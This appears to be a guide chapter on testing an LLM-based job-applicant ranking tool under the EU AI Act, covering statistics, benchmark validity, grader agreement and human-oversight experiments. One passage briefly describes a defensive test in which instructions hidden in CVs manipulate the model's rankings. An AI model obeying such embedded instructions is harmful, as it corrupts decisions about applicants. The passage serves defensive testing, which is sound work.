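Point 2(g) of Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory impacts. It also requires the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because of the word "all", a company that files only its favourable reports breaches the Act.

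The annex gives little more detail. The table lists the information another person would need in order to check a test, with invented entries for the ranking tool.

| Part | Entry for the ranking tool | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Tool 1.0, with the exact language model version, instructions to the model, scoring weights and settings | Whether the company tested the product it sells |
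| Protocol | Dated 3 May 2027: metric, threshold, groups, sample sizes, number of runs, treatment of missing scores | Whether the company set its criteria before it saw the results |
| Data description | Applications for 60 vacancies; how the company chose them, who graded them, which groups are scarce | Whether the test applicants resemble real ones |
| Raw logs | Every input, score, rank and error message, with the time | Whether the totals are right |
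| Results | Errors, totals and confidence interval for each group | How much of the result could be due to chance |
| Failures | Each applicant ranked too low, with the suspected cause | Whether the errors follow a pattern |
| Deviations | "Left out two vacancies on 9 June because the advertisements were missing. Results with and without them in annex D" | Whether changes to the plan favoured the tool |

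A date typed at the top of a test protocol is weak evidence of when the protocol was written, since anyone can type it later. Before the test begins, the company could apply an electronic timestamp to the protocol or deposit a copy with an outside party.

How missing answers are scored can noticeably change a result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 tasks that most people find easy. About 95% of the failed attempts were wrong answers, and nearly all the rest were refusals or answers cut off at a length limit. The researchers counted refusals and cut-off answers as failures, and also published what the scores would have been otherwise. On their strictest measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, but would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had counted as correct.

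The ranking tool could have the same problem. If the language model refuses to score a CV, the applicant may never appear on the recruiter's list. A protocol that excluded such cases from the calculation would leave out applicants who were, in effect, rejected.

Checklists rarely require this much detail. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no questions on whether providers have documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether they have completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes to both with a record that lacked most of the parts in the table.

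### Confidence intervals and small groups

Suppose the company's protocol allows the tool to wrongly reject at most 10% of qualified applicants in each group. The tool ranks applicants but doesn't reject them, so the company counts an applicant as wrongly rejected if its graders found them qualified but the tool puts them in the bottom half of the list, where the company expects few recruiters to look. In the test, this happens to 80 of 1,000 qualified applicants in group A and 8 of 100 in group B.

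The measured rate is 8% in both groups, below the threshold. These rates come from samples, so a different set of applicants would have given somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If the company repeated the test many times with new samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates, because it remains reliable when samples are small or errors are rare. Its two ends are

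(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of applicants and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For group B, p is 0.08 and n is 100. The formula gives a midpoint of 9.6% and a margin of 5.4 percentage points on either side.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 80 of 1,000 | 8 of 100 |
| Measured rate | 8% | 8% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 6.5% to 9.8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
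| Whole interval below 10%? | Yes | No |

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the tool meets the threshold for group A. For group B, 100 applicants are too few to show whether the tool meets the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15% of qualified applicants. The equal percentages also do not show that the tool treats the groups equally, because a similar calculation puts the true rate for group B anywhere from about 4 points lower than group A's to 7 points higher.

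The company could have foreseen this. With 100 qualified applicants, the whole interval falls below 10% only if the tool makes at most four errors. A tool with a true error rate of 8% would make so few errors in only about one test out of eleven. If the measured rate stayed at 8%, the company would need about 865 qualified applicants from group B to pass. Group A passed narrowly. The tool made 80 errors for that group, and 82 would have pushed the upper end of its interval just above 10%.

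If the company cannot find 865 such applicants, it should report the wide interval and explain how it responded. It might narrow the intended purpose, require recruiters to read every application from the affected occupations, or collect more data after release. Pooling the two groups would not solve the problem. The interval for the combined result, 88 errors in 1,100, ends just below 10%, but almost all of those applicants are in group A, so the result provides little evidence about group B.

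The Act does not specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval must be below the threshold. Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance, and the result for group B is weak evidence of it, although a provider could argue that 8% is sufficient because it is below 10%. The protocol should specify in advance which figure to compare with the threshold and which confidence level to use.

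The Wilson formula treats applicants as independent, but one badly worded advertisement could cause errors for everyone who applied to that vacancy. Kelly and colleagues faced a similar problem because they wrote their tasks in groups of four variants. They calculated most of their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random, and the company could do the same with vacancies. No formula corrects for test applicants who do not resemble real ones, or for wrong labels, which are likely where the human graders disagreed.

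### Tests without failures

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If its failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

In the invented technical file, the company hid instructions to the language model in 300 CVs, and one of them still rose in the ranking after the company had added a filter. If the company improves the filter, repeats the attack on 300 new CVs and none of them rises, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 attacks of this kind succeed. To claim fewer than 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

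Test results support claims only about attacks like the ones the company tried. Attackers do not choose their methods at random from the company's test set, and an applicant who finds a new trick may share it with thousands of others. For cybersecurity, testing varied attacks is therefore more useful than testing many near-copies.

The same caution applies to perfect scores. Several models in the study by Kelly and colleagues solved at least one task in all 136 groups. The researchers reported this as 100%, with an interval that had a lower bound of 97.3%.

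### Sensitive data in bias tests

To calculate error rates by group, the company has to know which people belong to each group. Ordinary data protection rules apply to data on sex and age, while data on ethnic origin, religion and health, including disability, falls under the conditions of Article 4a.

The company may use such data only if synthetic data would not be enough, so it could begin with pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether a Turkish name lowers the score. This test would not show whether the tool undervalues the careers that applicants of Turkish origin actually have, which may include foreign diplomas or work in a family business. If the company recorded that limitation, it would have a reason to use real data to test how the tool scores those careers.

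According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the company must also limit re-use of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and keep it from other parties. The company therefore could not send applicants' ethnic origin to the firm behind the language model. It could instead run the CVs through the tool without that information, match the scores to the groups in a closed environment, and later delete the sensitive data while keeping the number of errors and applicants in each group. An inspector could recalculate the confidence intervals from those counts but could not check whether the company had assigned people to the right groups.

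The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent an outside auditor from making that check. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list auditors and cloud companies among the third parties from whom a provider should protect such data. The groups that most need more data are also the hardest to protect because, as they point out, pseudonymisation may fail in small applicant pools, where a few details can identify a person.

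Article 4a already applies, although the high-risk duties do not. Providers need it to prepare for those duties, according to Recital 9 of the Omnibus, so the company can rely on it for its tests in 2027. The article also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use sensitive data to find and correct serious biases under the same conditions. It does not require them to look for such biases. An employer could use it to check the tool's rankings of its own applicants.

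### Consistency across repeated runs

Articles 9 and 15 both require a system to perform consistently. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a score from a single run may be weak evidence of consistency. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents attempted tasks three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Only 79% of the individual results were the same all three times, although the overall scores hardly changed between seeds.

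The ranking tool might behave the same way. Its average error rate could stay at 8% in every run while the applicants it wrongly rejects change each time. The average would meet the company's threshold, but whether a particular nurse gets an interview would depend partly on when the recruiter ran the tool.

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure this kind of unreliability. They wrote four slightly different versions of each task and ran each model six times on every version. They then calculated how often a model would be right on all of 16 attempts, four at each version. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew under the stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries and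 29.4 points on the 16 attempts.

Across the models, about half of the lost points came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it sometimes got right. A provider could reduce the intermittent errors by running the tool three times and averaging the scores, but this would not reduce the consistent ones.

These figures do not predict how often a model would fail in a recruitment office, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text alone, the nine best models were right on all 16 attempts for 83% to 97% of the tasks. The company could easily adapt the method by submitting each test CV several times, then again with the sections in another order or the dates in another format, and recording how far the applicant moves in the list. Its protocol might require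 95% of applicants to stay within five places.

### The tested and the released configuration

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it, and changing one setting can change the result substantially. Many language models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, reducing this setting from maximum to low cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the 16-attempt measure from 67.6% to 35.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks barely changed. If the company tested its tool on a high setting and then released it on a low one to save money, the test results would not apply to the released product.

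The configuration can also change without the company doing anything. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their main tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to develop the questions, and redirected requests for it to a newer model. A ranking tool that still called the old model by name would have received its scores from the new one.

A record that leaves the configuration unclear can also lead to disputes. Suppose the company tests the language model directly through the supplier's developer interface, bypassing its own filters, screens and scoring rules. If the report does not mention this, an inspector who gets worse results through the recruiters' screens cannot tell whether the tool has changed or the two tests measured different things.

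The company should run the final test on the version it will release, through the screens recruiters will use, and log the interface and settings for every result. It would also need a shorter set of tests to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Testing language models in recruitment

Punzi and colleagues, working with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied recruitment tools built on another firm's language model. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions for providers. Several questions concern problems that older recruitment software has to a lesser degree or not at all.

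Older programs usually work in separate steps that a tester can examine. They extract the facts from a CV, convert them into a form the computer can compare with the advertisement, and calculate a score. A language model may do all of this at once. If it ranks a nurse with a foreign diploma too low, the company may be unable to tell whether the model misread the diploma or read it correctly but gave it too little weight, and these errors need different corrections.

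If the model is closed, with its code and data kept private by the developer, the company cannot inspect how it works internally but can still vary the input and observe the output. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing one part of a CV at a time to see how the score changes, and simulating applicants with different profiles. Such tests could show, for instance, that deleting the name of a university lowers an applicant's ranking by 15 places. They cannot show why, and they only reveal effects that someone thought to look for. With an open model, the company could also analyse directly which features contributed to a score.

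Language models can also distort the test data. Suppose the company uses the licensed model to convert CVs into a standard format before its graders see them. If the model drops foreign diplomas, the graders will judge those applicants as harshly as the tool does, and the test will show high agreement between them. The graders should therefore work from the original documents.

Punzi and colleagues ask whether the test data reflects differences in how applicants present themselves, including their use of AI tools. Applications from 2021 would contain hardly any CVs written with a chatbot, so a tool that did well on them might be less able to separate strong from weak applicants in 2028.

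The questions are a good starting point for a protocol, but they contain no thresholds, and Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated them with users in real recruitment settings. The questions on sensitive data still refer to Article 10(5), which Article 4a has replaced.

### Public benchmarks as evidence

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The language model's supplier will probably offer the company the model's benchmark scores, and the company may want to include them in its file. The value of these scores depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of "reasoning" has low construct validity if a model can pass it using memorized answers.

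*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers presenting language model benchmarks, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks and justified its conclusions. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Almost half of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

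A second expert who checked a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately with the first, and the review left out benchmarks that companies had published on their own. But the gaps it found in statistics are so wide that the experts' disagreement could hardly explain them. A benchmark score that a company copied into its file would usually lack a confidence interval.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the risk-related capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. They first checked its sorting against expert judgments on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological,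 radiological or nuclear threats.

The large categories were less informative than their question counts suggested. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of a model's tendency to invent facts, but most came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where a wrong answer may only reflect a lack of knowledge. One benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the questions about discriminatory bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes in ambiguous situations. It does not test how the model ranks job applicants, so a good score would not show that the ranking tool is fair.

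Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are insufficient proof of compliance. Their figures support this for the six benchmarks they chose, but are weaker evidence about the full range of testing that developers do. Their survey of developers' reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic had used SecureBio, a biosecurity test that was not among the six. Developers also run specialised tests for dangerous capabilities.

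In COMPL-AI (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI translated the Act's requirements into tests and ran them on 12 language models. They found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Newer models have since replaced those 12, so the scores are now of historical interest. The tests also examine only the model, whereas the high-risk requirements apply to the finished system.

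Benchmark scores can still help the company choose between suppliers, but the checklist by Bean and colleagues is more useful for the company's own tests. For the ranking tool, following the checklist would mean defining "qualified" precisely, checking whether the layout of a CV affects the result, selecting applications systematically rather than by convenience, and analysing the errors. The checklist also recommends holding back some of the test items. If developers keep adjusting the tool until it does well on the same 1,100 applicants, they will have fitted it to those people, and its results will be weak evidence of how it performs on anyone else. The final test should therefore use applications that the developers have never seen.

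### The lack of a numerical pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure, and providers define the thresholds for their own tests. A provider can therefore choose a threshold it already expects to meet. One company could allow its tool to reject 10% of qualified applicants and a competitor could allow 25%, and both could report that they had passed. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examined the rules on robustness and cybersecurity and also found shortcomings in Article 15. They present their analysis as a contribution to future standards, guidelines and benchmarks.

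The usual reply is that no single accuracy figure could suit every system. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Software that sorts patients by urgency could not be allowed to miss one emergency in ten, while a tool that suggests interview questions could be wrong more often without much harm. The kinds of error that are acceptable also depend on the use. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case, but an employer with a single vacancy must reject most applicants.

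This explains why the Act has no general pass mark, but not why it has none for particular uses, such as ranking job applicants. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are drafting standards on accuracy and bias. Until these exist, an inspector has to judge the company's reasons for its threshold.

The company should therefore base its 10% limit on evidence that an inspector can examine. It could ask experienced recruiters to sort the same applications without the tool. If they wrongly rejected 14% of the qualified applicants, a tool that met the 10% limit would do better than they did. If they wrongly rejected only 5%, the tool could meet the limit and still make hiring worse.

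Even a well-chosen limit for each group can allow a large difference between groups. A tool that rejected 1% of qualified applicants from group A and 9% from group B would satisfy the protocol. The company also needs a limit on the difference between groups, and a larger sample from group B to test it.

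## Review by people before release

Companies use the phrase "human review" for three activities. Recruiters may grade a sample of applications to compare with the ranking tool's results. Managers may approve and sign the test reports. The people who will oversee the tool may also take part in a trial that measures whether they can spot and correct its mistakes. Managers can sign the reports even if the graders disagreed, and a busy recruiter could still miss a bad ranking from a tool that did well in the grading.

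The Act does not expressly require human grading, although a recruitment company could hardly measure accuracy without it. Annex IV requires the "responsible persons" to sign every test report, and point 2(e) of that annex requires the technical file to assess the human oversight measures. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Neither oversight provision expressly requires a trial with real users, but a provider may choose to run one, and it would be good evidence.

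### A protocol for graders

Every error rate in the company's file depends on its graders, because they decide which applicants count as qualified. The company should record each grader's relevant experience, such as six years of recruiting hospital nurses, and keep the exact instructions the graders followed.

Graders should not see the tool's scores or each other's verdicts, since either could influence them. The record should explain how the company chose the applications. If the company deliberately included more applicants from small groups, it must adjust for this when it calculates overall figures.

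When graders disagree, the company should keep both original verdicts and the reason for the final decision. If it keeps only the final verdicts, nobody can later calculate how often the graders disagreed. If the graders settle a disagreement by discussion, the junior one may defer to the senior one, whereas a third recruiter who reads the application afresh gives an independent opinion.

### Cohen's kappa

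Two graders who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two recruiters each read the same 200 applications and each call 60 of them suitable.

| | B: suitable | B: unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suitable | 45 | 15 | 60 |
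| A: unsuitable | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The two recruiters agree on 45 + 125 = 170 applications, or 85%. Each recruiter calls 30% of applicants suitable, so by chance both would say "suitable" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and "unsuitable" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" on a widely used scale, but the scale's boundaries are conventions. The Act sets no minimum. Recruiter B rejected 15 of the 60 applicants whom recruiter A found suitable, so the tool's measured error rate could change noticeably depending on which recruiter's verdicts the company used.

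Raw agreement is especially misleading when suitable applicants are rare. If each recruiter chose only 10 of the 200 and they had one choice in common, they would still agree on 182 applications, or 91%, but kappa would be about 0.05. They would agree more often than in the first example while inviting almost entirely different people to interview. The full table shows how little their choices overlap, so the company should file it with the kappa value.

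### Physicians as graders

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of its conversations, with 1,022 criteria, for use in Japan. A language model drafted the Japanese criteria, and a specialist physician accepted, rewrote or deleted each one. Two physicians who had not worked on the case then reviewed the criteria without knowing which the model had written. In the same session, they judged whether a chatbot's answer met each criterion.

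The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 judgments they both made, with a kappa of 0.51. Hisada and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but it would count as moderate on the scale mentioned above. The graders were licensed physicians applying specific written criteria, so a recruitment company that reported near-perfect agreement on something as loose as "suitability" would need to explain how its graders achieved it.

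When the physicians reviewed the criteria themselves, their raw agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was close to zero. Both physicians approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and they gave matching verdicts on almost none of the other 65. Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a known statistical effect that occurs when nearly all verdicts fall into one category. That explanation is sound, but a single reviewer would probably have missed many of the problems.

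The researchers, who included physicians, settled all the disagreements and released the revision logs so others can check their decisions. They acknowledge that their graders had just helped revise the criteria and were not an independent panel.

The study also shows that grading instructions need testing. More than a third of the problems the reviewers corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for recommended first aid, and in another case one criterion rewarded advice to stop a medication while a second penalised it. Other criteria reflected foreign health systems. When the researchers graded the same answers using criteria that had been translated but not adapted, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, although the 18 models stayed in roughly the same order. The ranking tool could have the same problem, since a grading rule written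 for British applications might penalise German applicants for including a photograph.

### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time and cost less. The automated grader in JHealthBench-L agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but 7.3% of its verdicts changed when it regraded the same answers against the same criteria.

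A model can agree with human graders on average and still be an unsafe substitute for them, because it may repeat the same error, such as undervaluing every foreign nursing diploma, while human errors may be scattered. If the company used its licensed language model both to rank applicants and to grade the rankings, one misreading could affect both, and the test would record the shared error as agreement. The company should therefore compare the automated grader with recruiters separately for each group of applicants, and preferably use a different model for grading.

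*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out a way to decide whether an automated grader is good enough. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria graded 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated ones. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. They used macro-F1, which averages separate accuracy scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader cannot score well by always choosing the more common verdict.

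The automated grader would pass if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes a pass more likely. A provider that uses this method should also set a minimum score. All 159 answers came from one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the procedure does not show how well the grader would judge another model's answers.

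### Signatures on test reports

A signature on a test report shows who took responsibility for it and when. An advanced electronic signature also lets a reader detect later changes to the document. Neither kind of signature proves that the signatory read the logs or understood the statistics. The Act does not define "responsible persons", so a provider has some freedom in choosing who signs. The requirement also covers tests of changes planned in advance, so the company would need a signed report each time it retrained the tool under such a plan.

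A signature on a test report is more informative when the signer is independent of the people who developed the system, but the Act does not require this independence. A head of product whose bonus depends on a January release has more reason to read an ambiguous result generously than a head of testing who reports to someone else. In a separate guide on human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends a governance structure that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors.

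The signatory should also be able to stop the release. If the head of testing signs the report on the inconclusive test for group B, the signature confirms only that the report is genuine, unless the company also needs the head of testing's separate approval to release the tool. With that requirement, the signature shows that someone with the power to refuse accepted the result. An inspector could ask to see earlier refusals. If a company's approvers have never delayed any of its forty releases, their approvals are weak evidence of scrutiny, although the products may have been excellent.

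The record should also include objections. In an invented example, the fairness lead objects on 14 November 2027 that the sample for group B is too small, and the release manager responds that recruiters will read every application from the affected occupations. An inspector could then check whether the instructions for use contain that rule. Companies have a reason to avoid recording objections, since an authority may later use them as evidence. One remedy is a form on which every signatory must state an objection or declare that they have none.

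### The abilities listed in Article 14

Article 14 concerns the people who will use or supervise the system after release. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, as appropriate. The company could check each ability with recruiters before release.

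| Ability in Article 14(4) | Possible check for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Show a list on which every applicant has the same score, and count who reports it |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Place qualified applicants near the bottom, and count who finds them |
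| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a score of 80 means |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Ask recruiters to shortlist the last applicant, and time them |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Stop a ranking halfway, and have recruiters finish the vacancy by hand |

The question about scores is hard because a recruiter can misread a score while believing it to be clear. In the invented file, about 80% of applicants with a score of 80 are suitable, but a recruiter might assume that such an applicant meets 80% of the job requirements or beats 80% of competitors. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information about a licensed model can also make oversight harder for the deployer. The company cannot explain a weakness to recruiters if its supplier never disclosed it.

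Point (b) only requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. A recruiter could describe the bias correctly in training and still accept a bad ranking. A provider could meet the wording with an on-screen warning, but the warning would not show that oversight works.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare stadium visitors' faces with a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

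The benefit depends on how independent the two judgments are. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure remains 20%. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the second may also defer to the first. The provider can reduce such deference by hiding the first verdict until the second person has decided.

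The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception covers some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage. The rule does not cover recruitment tools at all.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem that the system did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a way to measure errors of commission. Participants judge each case alone before seeing the advice, and researchers count how often they replace a correct first judgment with a wrong recommendation. This separates errors caused by the advice from those people would have made anyway.

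*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The measured rate of automation bias was below 10% in both samples. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which are the greater danger with the ranking tool. A recruiter will probably read the application of an unsuitable person ranked second, but may never open that of a well-qualified nurse ranked 310th.

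The effort needed to correct a mistake can also affect whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If a recruiter must fill in a form to move an applicant up the list but needs only one click to accept the ranking, the company's own design has made oversight harder.

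Similar effects occur in hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations that varied in racial bias. Participants' choices mirrored the bias even when it was moderate.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". They added up numbers for five minutes, as a substitute for a job, and played a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. The researchers used the results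 to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a fair model, and 477 received advice from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on its advice could lead to discrimination. Participants earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

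The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair model they showed no gender preference, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly with AI as without it.

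Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias. Their results show that a high rate of overrides does not prove effective oversight, because people can reject much of a system's advice and still follow the discriminatory part. An employer that cited frequent overrides of the ranking tool as a safeguard would need to show which rankings its recruiters had changed and whether the changes were right.

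The set-up differs from real hiring because participants saw six characteristics of each applicant and no CV. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the advice, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for a shift from relying on individual overseers to a wider system that regularly monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

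### Combined performance of people and AI

Older research has tested whether people and AI perform better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

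When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

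Those experiments predate today's models, but the pattern still poses a problem for Article 14. As systems improve, more overseers will be weaker than the system they are meant to correct. However, Article 14 oversight also aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a small loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if overseers prevented a few serious harms.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. With such feedback, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly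 different from zero. When people received no feedback, explanations of the AI's output were associated with clearly worse results (g = −0.31).

None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so Berger and colleagues cannot say that it caused the improvement. If it did, recruitment would be an unfavourable setting, because employers almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. The company could provide the missing feedback by giving reviewers training cases with known answers.

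### A trial with planted errors

AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which a system is made to produce some wrong outputs to test how its overseers respond. In one of its examples, an official must notice that a proposed welfare payment does not fit a family's income, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. The provider supplies this mode for test environments only, and the deployer uses it before putting the system into operation and for training. The provider should run its own trial before any sale, because its file must be ready by then.

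The company might enlist 40 recruiters from likely customers and give them lists based on old applications whose correct grades it already knows. Its own staff would be poor participants because they know the tool's weaknesses. The company should plant errors in some lists and leave others unaltered. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as ranking nurses with foreign diplomas too low, and should be fairly rare, since people who find a mistake on every page become unusually alert. Recruiters should have as little time as they would at work, and the company should set its pass marks before the test.

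*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the unaltered cases matter because a test must measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch the AI's errors. Someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In the trial, recruiters mark the applicants they consider suitable, and the rest count as rejected. The results here are invented.

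| Case | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable applicant moved into the top ten | 200 | 144 (72%) |
| Qualified applicant moved into the bottom half | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Qualified applicant left near the top | 400 | 376 (94%) |

Recruiters caught 45% of the planted errors overall. They noticed most of the unsuitable people ranked near the top but missed most of the qualified people ranked near the bottom.

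The company can combine these figures with its earlier tests. Of 1,000 qualified applicants, the tool ranks 80 too low. Recruiters would correct about 14 of those errors but wrongly reject about 55 of the 920 applicants the tool ranked correctly. About 121 qualified applicants, or 12%, would therefore be rejected, compared with 8% if the employer took the top half of the list. If recruiters working without the tool wrongly rejected 14%, the combination would be better than people alone and worse than the tool alone, which is the average pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

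The company could use these figures to fix specific problems. It could show recruiters a random selection of low-ranked applications to read in full, make overriding a ranking as easy as accepting it, and give recruiters feedback during training. It would then need to repeat the trial with new recruiters and new cases. The confidence intervals should account for each recruiter making many decisions.

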